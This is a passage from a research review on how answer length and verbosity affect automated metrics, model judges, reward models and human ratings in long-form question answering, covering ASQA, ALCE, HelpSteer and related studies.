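| BM25 | 3 | 310.9 | 30.0 | 14.7 | 20.3 | 17.3 |
| BM25 | 5 | 518.0 | 36.4 | 17.4 | 15.2 | 16.2 |

Using five DPR passages instead of one raised STR-EM from 29.3 to 50.8, while DR fell from 23.5 to 20.5. The STR-EM of 50.8 is within a point of what people reached in the 2022 study by searching for themselves, but the five-passage output is seven times as long as their answers.

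The extra text contained few new facts. The first passage contained an average of 0.89 required short answers and all five together contained 1.62, so another 414 words added less than one fact per question. The gains also shrank, as the simple coverage model predicts. The second and third passages together added 14.7 points of STR-EM, and the fourth and fifth added 6.8. In sample outputs, Papakostas and Papadopoulou found that the later passages were mostly irrelevant or repeated an answer from the first.

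With the weaker BM25 search, tripling the length barely changed DR, which went from 17.4 to 17.3. The two added passages raised Disambig-F1 by 39% with BM25, because it started at only 10.6, and by 30% with DPR. ROUGE-L fell by a little under 30% in both cases. DR therefore penalizes length less when a system starts with poor coverage, which is hard to justify from the reader's side, since 200 extra words take just as long to read.

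BART-large, a language model of about the same generation as T5, condensed the same five DPR passages into answers averaging 63.3 words. These answers scored 27.4 on DR, compared with 20.5 for the passages themselves, but STR-EM fell from 50.8 to 29.8. A reader who needed one of the omitted facts would have been better off with the full passages, so it is not obvious that the summary deserves the higher DR score in every case.

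Papakostas and Papadopoulou then ran a small human test in which two assessors compared pairs of systems without knowing which was which. The paper gives a single percentage for each criterion, which must be the share of votes for the first-named system. Otherwise, the assessors would have preferred BART-base to the larger BART-large, and one source passage to three, which would contradict the paper's conclusion that human impressions follow the automated metrics.

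| First system | Second system | DR, first and second | Comprehensiveness | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 3 passages | BART-base, 3 passages | 24.5, 23.7 | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| BART-large, 3 passages | BART-base, 3 passages | 27.5, 23.7 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| BART-large with extra training, 3 passages | BART-large, 3 passages | 27.7, 27.5 | 61% | 50% | 61% |
| BART-large, 3 passages | BART-large, 1 passage | 27.5, 24.9 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
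| Unedited DPR passage | BART-base, 1 passage | 23.5, 23.1 | 61% | 38% | 50% |
| BART-large, 1 passage | Unedited DPR passage | 24.9, 23.5 | 38% | 50% | 75% |

The last two rows repeat the 2022 comparison between a passage and a summary of it. When BART-base wrote the summary, the assessors found the passage more comprehensive but less fluent, and were evenly split on which was better overall. When BART-large wrote it, they still found the passage more comprehensive, and the passage also scored higher on STR-EM (29.3 to 26.0), but they chose the summary 75% of the time. The BART-large summaries averaged 54.7 words, compared with 103.5 for the passages.

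This is the most direct sign in either study that people may prefer shorter ASQA answers that contain less information, but it is a weak one. The paper does not report how many questions the assessors saw, and the eighteen percentages in the table take only four different values, which suggests there were few questions. DPR passages are also fixed 100-word slices of Wikipedia articles, so some probably begin or end awkwardly, which readers could dislike regardless of length.

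Some of the extra coverage in longer answers is also of doubtful value. Papakostas and Papadopoulou noticed that ASQA treats a question such as "What kind of car won the Daytona 500 this year?" as ambiguous and lists answers for 2017, 2016, 2015 and so on. Most people who ask that want only the current year's answer, but a response that gives only that loses most of the credit, while one that lists the winning cars for many years could earn all of it.

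Other listed answers are very specific. For a question about when Callie Torres arrives in *Grey's Anatomy*, the list has exact dates and episode titles. The system's answer correctly said she was introduced in season two but received no credit.

### Whether ROUGE-L is a fair restraint on length

DR relies on ROUGE-L to limit answer length, and Stelmakh and colleagues defend ROUGE-L as a way to enforce conciseness. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) had already reported serious faults in the metric, using ELI5, a collection of open-ended questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

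As a test, the researchers submitted answers that consisted of the question copied five times. On the validation questions, these answers scored 20.0, above two real systems that scored 16.1 and 18.5. On the test questions, they still beat one of the two. The researchers' own system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question averaged 21.2. But when volunteers compared the two, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time. They said both answers were often fluent but one eventually drifted off topic.

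ROUGE-L did not restrain length on ELI5 at all. Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers, which averaged 187 words, to various fractions of the original:

| Share of the answer kept | Words | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L after repeating the kept part to full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 30% | 55.7 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 100% | 187.3 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

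The score rose steadily with length. The last column shows that ROUGE-L did not penalize padding in this test. Repeating the first half of an answer doubled its length and added no information, but the score rose slightly, from 23.4 to 23.6.

The length of the references probably explains much of the result. ELI5 has about twelve reference answers per question, averaging 103 words, and the score uses only the best match. A long answer will often match a long reference, so the score penalizes length only in longer answers, or not at all. ASQA has two references of about 65 words, so the penalty starts at a much shorter length.

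The references in ASQA are also more alike than those in ELI5. Two ASQA answers to the same question had an average ROUGE-L of 49.6 with each other, compared with 16.9 for two ELI5 answers. Stelmakh and colleagues caution that their annotators worked from the same list of disambiguations, which may have inflated the agreement. Still, repeating the question eight times as the answer scored only 15.3 ROUGE-L on ASQA, about half the score of the next-lowest system.

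ROUGE-L lowers the score of very long ASQA answers, but it also rewards answers that only sound right. T5 with no passage scored 33.5 on ROUGE-L, above the unedited JPR passage at 30.5, although T5 included only 10.3% of the short answers and the passage included 45.0%. The raters preferred the passage, which had an overall score of 37.8, compared with 21.1 for T5.

Papakostas and Papadopoulou obtained a starker result by giving BART-base three random Wikipedia passages. Its answers scored 29.8 on ROUGE-L and 5.5 on STR-EM, while three relevant passages, returned unedited, scored 22.1 and 44.0. DR corrects both misrankings because a very low Disambig-F1 pulls the geometric mean down. When the gap in Disambig-F1 is smaller, an answer could gain on DR by imitating the annotators' style instead of being more useful.

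### How later work scored ASQA

Research on ASQA since 2022 has used two different sets of scores. Papers about resolving ambiguity tended to keep DR. Sun and colleagues reported a 1.9-point improvement in DR. *Tree of Clarifications* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reported Disambig-F1, ROUGE-L and DR. Its system prompts GPT-3 to split a question into more and more specific readings, discards the unhelpful ones, and writes an answer covering the rest. It scored 36.6 on DR, compared with 33.7 for the best T5 system of 2022 that had to find its own sources.

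That gain came entirely from coverage. Disambig-F1 was 33.7, compared with 26.4 for T5, while ROUGE-L was lower, at 39.7 compared with 43.0. The results tables in *Tree of Clarifications* do not include answer length, so the lower ROUGE-L could reflect longer answers or just different wording. Kim and colleagues also noticed that T5 with no passage roughly matched much larger language models on ROUGE-L despite its very low Disambig-F1, which they took as confirmation of Krishna and colleagues' finding.

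Papers about citing sources mostly use a different benchmark, ALCE, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. In ALCE, a system answers questions and cites a passage for each statement. One of the three question sets comes from ASQA. ALCE measures correctness on that set with exact-match recall, another name for STR-EM. The main results don't include Disambig-F1, ROUGE-L or DR.

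The ALCE instructions call for an "accurate, engaging, and concise answer", but the benchmark's correctness score for ASQA does not depend on conciseness. In the paper's results, five retrieved passages of 100 words each contain 56.8% of the required short answers, so a system that printed all five would score about 56.8. GPT-4 scored 41.3 when it wrote an answer from five passages and 44.4 when it had twenty.

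Gao and colleagues anticipated a milder version of this trick, in which a system returns the top passage and cites that passage as the source. To detect it, they rely on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human-written ones. The passage scores low because it is unnaturally long for an answer. Returning only the first two sentences of the passage also fails, because they cover too little.

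MAUVE is a limited safeguard, however. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) follows ALCE in cutting every text to its first 100 words before the comparison, so a 500-word answer gets the same MAUVE score as its own first 100 words. The paper leaves MAUVE out of its main analysis because the measure is unstable and sensitive to length. Leaving it out is reasonable for a measure of fluency, but it removes the only score in ALCE's main ASQA results that responded to length.

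ALCE scores QAMPARI, another of its question sets, differently. QAMPARI questions ask for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appears, and ALCE measures precision as well as recall, so wrong entries lower the score. It also gives full recall for five correct entries, on the grounds that users often want only a few examples. ALCE has no comparable rules for ASQA, where each listed reading counts equally however few people would ask about it.

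Researchers who use ALCE can still check length. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the benchmark's wider set of measures includes ROUGE-L and output length.

In 2026, *FineRef* still followed ALCE's approach and left DR and answer length out of its main results. It also added a stricter correctness measure that counts only information found in the retrieved passages. This excludes facts the model recalled from training, but an answer that copies the passages at length would pass easily. Five or six papers are too few to show how common each practice is, but among them only the 2022 and 2023 studies of passages and summaries reported length alongside the scores in their main results.

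## Tests of how answer length moves automated scores

The passages and summaries in the ASQA studies differed in more than length. Later experiments changed length more deliberately, either by asking a model for longer answers or by padding finished ones. Their results vary, mainly because the extra words only sometimes contain new facts.

### Asking one model for shorter and longer answers

Rubric scores tend to rise when a prompt asks for more detail. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* measured this effect on Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language set of medical questions with physicians' rubrics. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 406 clinical scenarios three times each, with prompts that asked for a concise but complete interpretation, simply an interpretation, or a detailed interpretation. A model judge graded the answers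 against the rubrics, and any answer containing a listed safety error scored zero.

The scenarios included 284 short cases that stated the clinical question and 122 full laboratory reports in which the model had to find the problem. The table shows how much the score rose per 1,000 characters, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Median length, concise to detailed | Gain on short cases | Gain on laboratory reports |
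|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 506 to 1,905 characters | 0.079 (0.056–0.104) | 0.052 (0.033–0.071) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 824 to 2,519 characters | 0.042 (0.024–0.060) | 0.057 (0.033–0.083) |

The average gain is 0.058 per 1,000 characters, on a scale from 0 to 1. At that rate, the extra 1,400 characters in DeepSeek's detailed answers would add about 0.08. The ten models tested on the full benchmark scored from 0.29 to 0.66 on the short cases and from 0.18 to 0.45 on the laboratory reports, so a gain of 0.08 could move a model up several places. However, each slope comes from a straight line through only three averages, so it does not show whether the gains shrink as answers grow, which the simple coverage model predicts.

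The researchers used the average slope to adjust all ten models' scores, subtracting points for answers longer than typical and adding points for shorter ones. On the short cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. On the laboratory reports, the order of the ten models stayed the same, although the score of the first-place model, a specialized medical system called OpenEvidence, fell from 0.447 to 0.424. If the slope from two models is roughly right for the other eight, length accounts for only a small part of the differences between models.

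A request for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, and the researchers acknowledge that their slope combines the two effects. Judging by the rubrics, the longer answers probably gained real content. About a quarter of the criteria for the laboratory reports concerned matching the case to published evidence, and they required an answer to state the relevant rule and name its source, although the prompts asked only for an interpretation. A short answer could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose those points, while a detailed answer had more room to cite a guideline. A doctor who wants to check the advice needs that citation, but other readers might not.

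Longer answers also give a model more chances to be wrong. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for texts of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words on 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. Their program split each text into single facts and checked each against a Wikipedia page, then against Google results if the page did not support it. On a sample of 786 facts, the program agreed with the majority of three human checkers 89% of the time.

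Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These losses in precision are too small to stop longer answers from scoring higher when a score rewards coverage. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains 4.8 times as many true facts as a 100-word one, and 8.6 times as many false ones. A count of required facts includes only the true ones. Even if a score took the geometric mean of coverage and factual precision, as DR does with Disambig-F1 and ROUGE-L, coverage would have to rise by only 4.4% to make up for the lost precision.

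The program also did not check whether facts were relevant. Zhao and colleagues dropped that step from an earlier method because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in GPT-4o's answers. Under their measure, the mention of the sewing machine in the longer France answer would count as one more correct fact.

They tested three explanations for the fall in precision. One was that early mistakes cause later ones, in which case a false opening should make the rest of a biography less accurate. They put errors into first sentences, such as the wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue. The text that followed was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original openings.

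Another possibility was that a model becomes less accurate after it has written a lot. The researchers had GPT-4o write about a person's early life, varied the length of that section from 100 to about 400 words, and then checked a 200-word section about the person's career. Precision in the career section barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The explanation the tests supported was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. When GPT-4o wrote one 400-word answer about a person's early life and another about their career, precision was 86.0%. When each answer covered both topics, precision was 88.3%, although the total number of words on each topic was the same. An ambiguous question also gives a model several topics to write about, so precision might not fall until the model has covered the readings it knows, after which it may be more likely to invent a reading. Zhao and colleagues did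 not test this, and most of their evidence comes from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

### Adding words without adding facts

To measure the effect of verbosity, an experiment has to add length without adding coverage. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, the longer answer expanded on the shorter one without adding new facts and was about 2.8 times as long. Five model judges chose the better answer or declared a tie. A judge's bias score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

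| Judge | Bias toward the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14. The results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are therefore clear, the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline, and the other two are consistent with no preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the expansions, and Soumik cautions that its filler may differ from what people write.

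Soumik treats a tie as the correct verdict because the two answers contain the same facts, and GPT-4o did well by that standard. But a reader who values conciseness would want the judge to choose the shorter answer. On balance, GPT-4o did not penalize the padding, and neither does STR-EM.

A judge that always chose the shorter answer would appear to reward conciseness on these pairs, even if it ignored content. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs in which the short version was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of the added pairs, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were not simply choosing short answers. These results are less informative about Llama and the Gemini models, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would get all 25 pairs right.

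Soumik also tried asking the judges to reason step by step, giving them general criteria to score, and showing them each pair in both orders. None of these methods reduced the bias toward length in every model.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, to the same content in plain prose (bias scores of 0.40 to 0.76). Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. Long chatbot answers often have more headings and lists, so in a test that does not control for formatting, a preference for bullet points could look like a preference for length.

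Some automated scorers penalize padding so heavily that they score a wrong answer above a padded correct one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. They used school mathematics problems because a solution can get longer without becoming more correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved each problem 100 times. The researchers selected one correct and one incorrect solution to each, then had the same model make the correct one wordier. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

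A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or verbose. All five models failed this test. The oldest, based on a 2021 architecture called DeBERTa, chose the correct solution no more often than chance when that solution was concise, but often chose it when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for long answers, and these models sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a verbose correct one.

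Fein and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between reward and answer length on RewardBench2, a varied set of ordinary answers. It was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model, as expected, and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalized verbose mathematics solutions. The correlation alone would suggest that Skywork-Llama-8B rewards length, but the model penalized added words in the controlled test. The two results are compatible because better answers in a varied set may also tend to be longer.

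Translation offers another way to hold content constant, because the source text determines what the translation should contain. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied metrics that score a translation without a human reference. In one experiment, they started with a segment of one or two sentences from an error-free human translation and added the segments that followed, up to five in all. All six metrics scored the longer passages lower in all ten language pairs, by 1.5 to 13.5 points on a 100-point scale that deducts 4 points for a single minor translation error.

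This result runs counter to the usual concern that metrics reward long answers, but it doesn't test verbosity, because the source text grew with the translation and the extra words were necessary and correct. The metrics were predicting nonexistent errors. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem in MetricX-24 to training data with few long, error-free passages. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length instead of total errors reduced the drop.

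Their other experiment held the source text constant. A language model rephrased each translation, and the researchers selected two versions of similar quality but different length. Two professional annotators then compared each pair without knowing which version had been selected as the shorter one. The researchers kept only the 1,759 pairs that both annotators rated equal. The table shows how often each metric scored the shorter version higher, with ties counted as half.

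| Metric | Type | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | trained on human ratings | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | trained on human ratings | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | trained on human ratings | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | model judge | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | model judge | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | model judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The metrics trained on human ratings tended to score shorter versions slightly higher, two of the model judges showed no length bias, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored longer versions higher. It also tended to score longer answers higher in Soumik's test.

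The differences in length were small. In about 60% of the pairs, the two versions differed by no more than about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), in passages that were usually several hundred tokens long. Larger differences may have larger effects. For translations into English, CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 53% of the pairs that differed by up to about 20 tokens, but in 69% of those that differed by 20 to 40.

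*PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested model judges in several languages. When human annotators rated two responses as tied but a model judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. This comparison is looser because tied responses may contain different facts. One could be more complete and the other clearer. Human annotators also sometimes favored longer responses. When Hindi annotators compared responses for relevance, they preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. Compared with human annotators, GPT-4o-mini leaned toward longer responses by 11.3 points, while Qwen2.5-7B leaned slightly toward shorter ones.

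### Comparing answers from different writers

Most evidence that length raises scores comes from answers that different models wrote in their usual way. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares medical answers to the same question scored by the same judge, controlling for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position in the list. On one set of questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher and scored 0.59 points more on a rubric. In a set of longer conversations, the difference reached 3 places and 1.23 points. These comparisons rule out some alternative explanations, such as one model being both wordier and better than the rest, but they don't rule out coverage, because a model's longer answers may also be more complete.

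In Lin's study of Taiwanese examination answers, length and score had a typical correlation of +0.60 to +0.74 among answers to the same question, depending on the judge. Yet the two model families scored almost the same overall despite writing answers of very different lengths. Three configurations of Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 520 characters per answer and averaged 0.875, while three configurations of GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 230 and averaged 0.868.

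Lin calls this an aggregation reversal, better known as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when someone combines the groups. Here is an invented example with two writers and three questions:

| | Writer of short answers | Writer of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Question 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Question 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.83 |

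The longer answer scores higher on two of the three questions, so the typical within-question correlation is positive. The averages are equal because the shorter answer scores higher on the third question by a larger margin. Unlike an average, a rank correlation ignores the size of these margins.

Lin's explanation is that longer answers to the same question tend to be more complete. Differences in length between writers also reflect style. One writer may need twice as many words as another to meet the same criteria, and a judge with a rubric gives no points for the extra words.

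The two family averages are not enough to show that longer answers got no bonus. If Claude Sonnet 5 gave slightly weaker answers to these questions, a bonus for length could have offset the difference. The comparison within the GPT-5.6 Luna family is more convincing. Its average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 as reasoning effort increased, while its answers stayed about the same length, so the scores responded to something other than length. With only 24 questions and no human graders, the study still cannot exclude a small length bonus.

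Comparisons across writers can also show how different metrics respond to the same long outputs. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) evaluated 39 models on German public administration tasks, including summarization. They scored the summaries with several metrics, including BERTScore and a measure of factual correctness. BERTScore matches words in the output to words in the reference by meaning instead of spelling. Like ROUGE-L, it has a precision component that falls when extra words match nothing. To measure factual correctness, a model judge breaks both texts into claims and computes an F1 score over them.

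BERTScore fell as summaries grew longer relative to the reference, with a correlation of −0.37. Factual correctness had almost no correlation with length. As a result, GPT-OSS 120B ranked second on factual correctness and 29th on BERTScore.

An F1 score over claims should also penalize extra material, because every unmatched claim lowers precision. Dalerci and colleagues found that the judge condensed long summaries into about as many claims as short ones, which removed the filler before the score was calculated. Claim-based precision can penalize verbosity only if the list of claims includes the unwanted ones. The two metrics diverged for only six of the 39 models, and the summaries from those six averaged more than three times the reference length.

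Wordier models scored lower on the benchmark's question-answering task, but this is little evidence of verbosity's effect on scores because the wordiest models were also weak. One of them, SmolLM 1.7B, gave answers 52 times as long as the references. Dalerci and colleagues note that they had no strong but verbose model to compare.

Xian and colleagues made a similar comparison that included ASQA. They divided the answers in each of three datasets into five equal groups by length. ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer. Claude 3.5's scores rose with length on ASQA, while the average scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 stayed fairly stable. But the lowest scores from these two judges rose, which means they seldom gave a long answer a very low mark. The researchers did not see this pattern in human ratings.

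The paper's introduction reports no significant length bias in model judges, but its conclusion describes a tendency to favor longer answers. The ASQA results are mixed. Scores from one judge clearly trended upward with length, while the minimum score rose for the other two. The long answers may also have contained more of the required facts, but then human ratings of correctness and informativeness might have risen too.

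### Separating verbosity from added coverage

Only the tests that held content constant can show how a scorer treats verbosity. Soumik's expanded answers, the wordier mathematics solutions and the paraphrased translations all do this. The paraphrases have the strongest check on quality, because two people reviewed every pair, but they differ least in length. Soumik's design also includes answers with content removed, which can expose a judge that prefers shorter answers even when they leave content out.

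Asking a model for more detail tests how much it can raise its score by writing more. For someone choosing a model from a leaderboard, that may be more useful to know than the effect of length alone. But the increase combines the effects of adding facts the reader needed, adding facts the reader did not need, and any bonus for length itself. Comparisons between different writers also include differences in ability and style.

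To separate these effects for rubrics, researchers could take finished answers, add text that meets no further criteria, and have the judge grade both versions. Any rise in the score would be a grading error. If the judge made no such errors, any rise in scores when a prompt asks for more detail would have to come from criteria that the longer answers met. Neither Med Evidence Bench's length test nor Lin's study included this comparison.

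## How people rate answers that are accurate but too long

A score that ignores padding is misleading only if readers mind the padding. In most studies, human raters mind missing or false information more than padding, and they often choose the longer of two answers. How often they do depends on how well they know the subject, how long the answers already are, and what the researchers ask them.

### What experts and crowd workers look for

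People who know a subject seem to care more about omissions than about excess. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 people with degrees in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history. For each Reddit question, an expert read two answers, chose the better one and wrote a paragraph explaining why, which took 15 to 30 minutes. The experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs of answers. Of these, 75 paired a popular human answer with one from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and the rest paired two human answers.

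The researchers then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Experts gave completeness as a deciding reason 12 times and crowd workers 6 times. Crowd workers were much more likely than experts to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail. In both groups, the most common deciding reason was that an answer was easy to understand.

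One expert preferred an answer about baldness because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, while the other answer offered a single theory. The expert added that both answers had missed genetics. A crowd worker preferred an answer that was "much more concise" and also covered two possible meanings of the question, and criticized the other as overly detailed.

Xu and colleagues suggest that crowd workers rely on conciseness partly because they can judge it. Workers can easily see that one of the two France answers is almost four times as long as the other, but they would need to know about 1830 to notice that a king is missing.

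The comparison is limited because the two groups judged different questions. The experts also had to assess on a form whether each answer addressed every aspect of the question, which may explain some of their attention to completeness. The form covered irrelevant information too, but not length. Still, at least one expert considered length, praising an answer about inflation as concise and easy for a beginner while conceding that there was more to say.

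The experts often chose the longer answer. In economics and law, the typical GPT-3 answer was more than 50% longer than the typical human one, and experts chose GPT-3 90% of the time. In history, human answers averaged 356 words and GPT-3's averaged 85, and experts chose the human answer 76% of the time. The pattern was weaker in other fields. In biology, GPT-3's answers were also typically longer, but experts chose them only 53% of the time. Most fields had only ten of these comparisons, and one expert judged all the law questions.

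### Why automated metrics missed the experts' choices

Xu and colleagues tested 12 automated metrics on 3,478 comparisons from their own data and from earlier ratings in WebGPT and in Krishna and colleagues' study of Reddit answers. The table shows how often some of these metrics, and a rule of always choosing the longer answer, picked the answer that people preferred. Choosing at random would do so about 50% of the time.

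| Method | Experts | WebGPT, human against model | WebGPT, two model answers | Krishna, human against model | Krishna, two model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 68% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 48% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 53% | 53% | 43% | 52% |
| BERTScore | 57% | 57% | 51% | 46% | 61% |
| Longformer, trained on WebGPT ratings | 67% | 62% | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-3, trained on WebGPT ratings | 69% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 51% |
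| Another human rater | 80% | 73% | 73% | – | – |

On the expert pairs, the length rule did better than every metric except the trained GPT-3, which scored one point higher. There were only 129 of these pairs, so the standard error is about 4 points and the top three methods are effectively tied. All three are well above chance but well below the 80% agreement between experts. On the other sets, the length rule ranged from 48% to 61%, so it isn't a reliable measure of quality. Xu and colleagues call the correlation with length spurious and take the rule's success as a sign that the metrics are fragile.

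The metrics performed poorly for several reasons. ROUGE and BERTScore compare an answer with a reference, but an open question has many good answers that share little wording. Other metrics measure one quality well but miss the rest. QAFactEval, which checks an answer against source documents, scored the more factual answer higher in 69% of WebGPT's comparisons between human and model answers, but scored the better answer overall higher in only 50%. Experts also disagreed about how to weigh conflicting qualities, such as completeness and conciseness, so no fixed metric can match every expert.

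None of the 12 metrics counts required facts, because these questions have no list of correct answers, so the study provides little evidence about STR-EM or Disambig-F1. For ASQA, the better evidence comes from the ratings that Xian and colleagues collected. Exact matching followed those ratings only moderately, but more closely than ROUGE-L did.

### How researchers tell raters to treat length

Researchers who collect ratings to train language models often give raters detailed rules about length. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) published their rules and the resulting ratings in *HelpSteer2*. About 1,000 American workers rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and the final dataset has 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

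The verbosity scale runs from the shortest possible reply to one that is particularly long for the prompt. Raters judge length against what the prompt requested, so two answers with the same number of words can get different marks. One worked example gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks, yes or no, whether it contains religious comments. The reply "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while an eight-word sentence saying that there are no such comments gets 2 and 3. Both get full marks for correctness. The reply "Charles X until August, then Louis Philippe I" to the France question is also eight words long, but would presumably count as succinct.

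Under the guidelines, an answer can get a high mark for verbosity either because it repeats itself or because it is full of "rich and insightful detail". Verbosity here therefore covers more than length that adds nothing the reader needs, and a high mark is not necessarily a criticism.

Raters mark some kinds of padding elsewhere on the form. In the longer France answer, they would tick a box for irrelevant information, under correctness, because of the sewing machine, and a box for repetition, under coherence, because of the closing summary. The coronation at Reims is relevant, true and mentioned only once, so neither box applies. It could raise the verbosity mark, but it would lower the helpfulness mark only if the rater decided it made the answer less useful.

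The ratings show little connection between verbosity and helpfulness. The table compares these ratings with those from the original HelpSteer dataset, which has shorter answers and mostly one rater per answer. The last row estimates how much helpfulness rises with length, using the published correlations and standard deviations.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |
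| Average verbosity rating | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with length | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Rise in helpfulness per 1,000 characters (0–4 scale) | 0.45 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.06 means that verbosity accounts for less than half of 1% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the HelpSteer2 raters less than the earlier ones, which they welcome because training a model on the ratings then rewards length less. Diminishing returns could also explain the drop, since answers of about 500 characters often have room for something useful, while many answers of 1,500 characters already contain what the reader needs. The datasets also differ in their prompts and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison cannot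 separate these explanations.

A correlation near zero also doesn't show that raters ignored length. If they disliked both answers that were too short and answers that were too long, the two effects could cancel out. The same could happen if they rewarded useful detail and penalized repetition, since both count as verbosity. Raters also agreed less about verbosity (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about helpfulness (0.79), and such noise weakens any correlation.

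For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had more than 6,400 people compare pairs of answers, producing 40,476 rated pairs. Their guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness, coherence, verbosity and complexity. They tell raters that verbosity should not directly affect the choice in most cases, because a good answer can be short or long. If two answers otherwise tie, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one.

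An answer must be free of unnecessary information to get the top mark for helpfulness, and irrelevant or repeated material lowers its mark for coherence. A rater who follows these rules should therefore prefer the 28-word France answer to the 109-word one. If a question is ambiguous, raters should generally prefer the answer that addresses the ambiguity, so "Charles X" alone would probably lose to either of the fuller answers. However, raters should not fault an answer for following a natural reading that nobody would misunderstand.

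In one example from the guidelines, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the Spain answer because the user asked who won. A score that gave equal credit for the winner, the date and the city would be higher for the England answer, which gets two of the three facts right.

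When raters explained their choices, 31.2% of the explanations contained words about length or detail, such as "concise", "longer" or "detailed". About half contained words related to correctness, and about half contained words related to coherence. The researchers put "brief" and "thorough" in the same category, so we can't tell from the 31.2% whether raters preferred shorter or longer answers. The share was highest, at 38.0%, for programming questions, where the guidelines told raters to check that the code had enough explanatory comments.

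### Whether raters prefer length or information

One objection to using human ratings as the standard is that people, like automated scorers, may favor long answers for poor reasons. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared people with model judges on answers in several languages. Both slightly favored the longer answer, people a little more than the models. The model judges chose the longer answer in about 60% of comparisons when the difference was 40 to 100 words, but their preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, because the models that wrote them were weak in some of the languages.

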